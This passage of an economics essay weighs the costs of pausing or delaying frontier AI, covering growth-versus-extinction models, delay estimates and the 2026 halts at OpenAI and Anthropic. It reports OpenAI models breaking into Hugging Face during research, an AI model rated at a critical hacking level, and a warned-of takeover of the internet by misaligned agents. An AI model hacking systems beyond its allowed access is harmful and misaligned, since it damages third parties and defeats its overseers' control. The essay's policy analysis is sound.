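Whether a delay is worthwhile depends most on the size of the loss it might prevent. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that were the worst possible outcome, a 75-day delay would have to cut its probability by about 21 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a large reduction. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on the risk of much larger disasters.

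The medical example can be tested without assigning a monetary value to life. If a wait leads to 205,000 deaths and extinction would kill about 8 billion people, the wait saves more lives on average than are lost to it when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0026 percentage points.

Repeated delays cost more. If each year's models add another $500 billion a year in value, and a rule leaves the whole industry permanently 75 days behind, the delay costs $103 billion every year. The example also assumes that customers wait for the new capability. Amodei's proposal would let a developer sell a new model immediately but not use it to build better ones, so customers would bear the cost later, when the next models arrived late.

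Two estimates suggest how much a waiting period might delay more capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. The median delay was about two months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

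At $500 billion a year, a delay of 126 days would cost about $173 billion, about twice as much as one of 60 days. But 126 days is much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. These figures give some support both to critics who think a waiting period would be ruinous and to safety researchers who think it would be too short, though the two estimates share a model and so are not independent. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause.

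Even a delay that does little harm is useless if nobody uses it to reduce the risk, and one that put a more reckless developer in the lead could increase the risk. If the total risk is 1%, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is a hundredth of it, which sounds achievable. If the total is below 0.01%, no delay could reduce it by that much. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such probabilities have no sound basis applies here too, but the calculation at least shows what someone who supports or opposes a delay has to believe.

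### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones treats the question more fully in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, a society uses AI for *T* years and then stops. During those years, consumption grows at a rate *g*, but each year there is a probability *δ* that AI kills everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c* to *c* × e^(*gT*), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−*δT*). The society chooses *T* to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing that level of consumption brings.

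The best time to stop using AI is when a year of life becomes worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the yearly growth rate with AI and *δ* is the yearly risk that AI causes extinction. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about 6 times a year's consumption today. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the society should start using AI and stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so the society should never start.

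The answer also depends heavily on how much people benefit from becoming richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the society in the 1% example should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be 33%. If wellbeing levels off faster as people get richer (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the society should stop after about four and a half years, when the cumulative chance of extinction would be about 4%.

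Jones finds that people should tolerate much more existential risk if AI would extend their lives through better medicine as well as raising their consumption. A very rich person gains little from consuming more, but an extra year of healthy life is valuable to rich and poor alike. If AI could extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, taking the gamble would increase their expected years of life as long as the chance of immediate death was below 50%. This is the strongest economic argument against a long pause, provided that AI would deliver the cures.

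The simple model compares using AI with stopping, with no option to wait while researchers make AI safer, so it cannot directly give the value of a 75-day delay. But it does show that a delay might be valuable if it helped researchers discover whether the yearly risk was 1% or 2%, because that could change the best policy from decades of use to none at all.

### What the companies' own halts cost

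The only observed costs come from halts that companies imposed on themselves. In July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored some of that work fairly quickly under tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning (a training stage that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

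On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It tightened its controls again and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the critical rating, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Meanwhile, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

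OpenAI said its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computation used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a figure that excludes the delayed training. Leaving 100,000 H100 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million to $134 million at a rental price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. OpenAI's chips were probably not all idle, though, because it continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers. The clearest lasting cost is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

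Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to MPR News. The delay might have saved the company money if an earlier listing would have gone badly.

Anthropic initially saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company thought its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But by November it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using a new one to help build its successors.

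Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Because Anthropic's other research continues, Lifland estimates that the delay to pretraining will set back dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Both may be right, since a company can lose sales and staff time to a delay that doesn't slow AI much. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter period of 14 days to pressure from investors and competitors.

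#### Whether policy or an accident caused the halts

OpenAI attributes its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The two-week pause followed an accident in which OpenAI's models hacked another business, and the company would have had to secure its systems even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. In September, David Sacks similarly told AI companies to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic, since they could be liable for enormous damages after a serious cyberattack.

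The extra delay to Astra is more attributable to policy aimed at catastrophic risk. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level. But the framework is the company's own, and no law or official ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The Hugging Face incident probably also made the company more cautious about Astra, so nobody can precisely divide the cost of the delay between the incident and the framework.

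Anthropic's delay is a clearer example of a halt to prevent catastrophe, because Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted it. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it would have had reason to fix many of those anyway because it holds customers' data. Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone training again if it is not satisfied with its safeguards in January.
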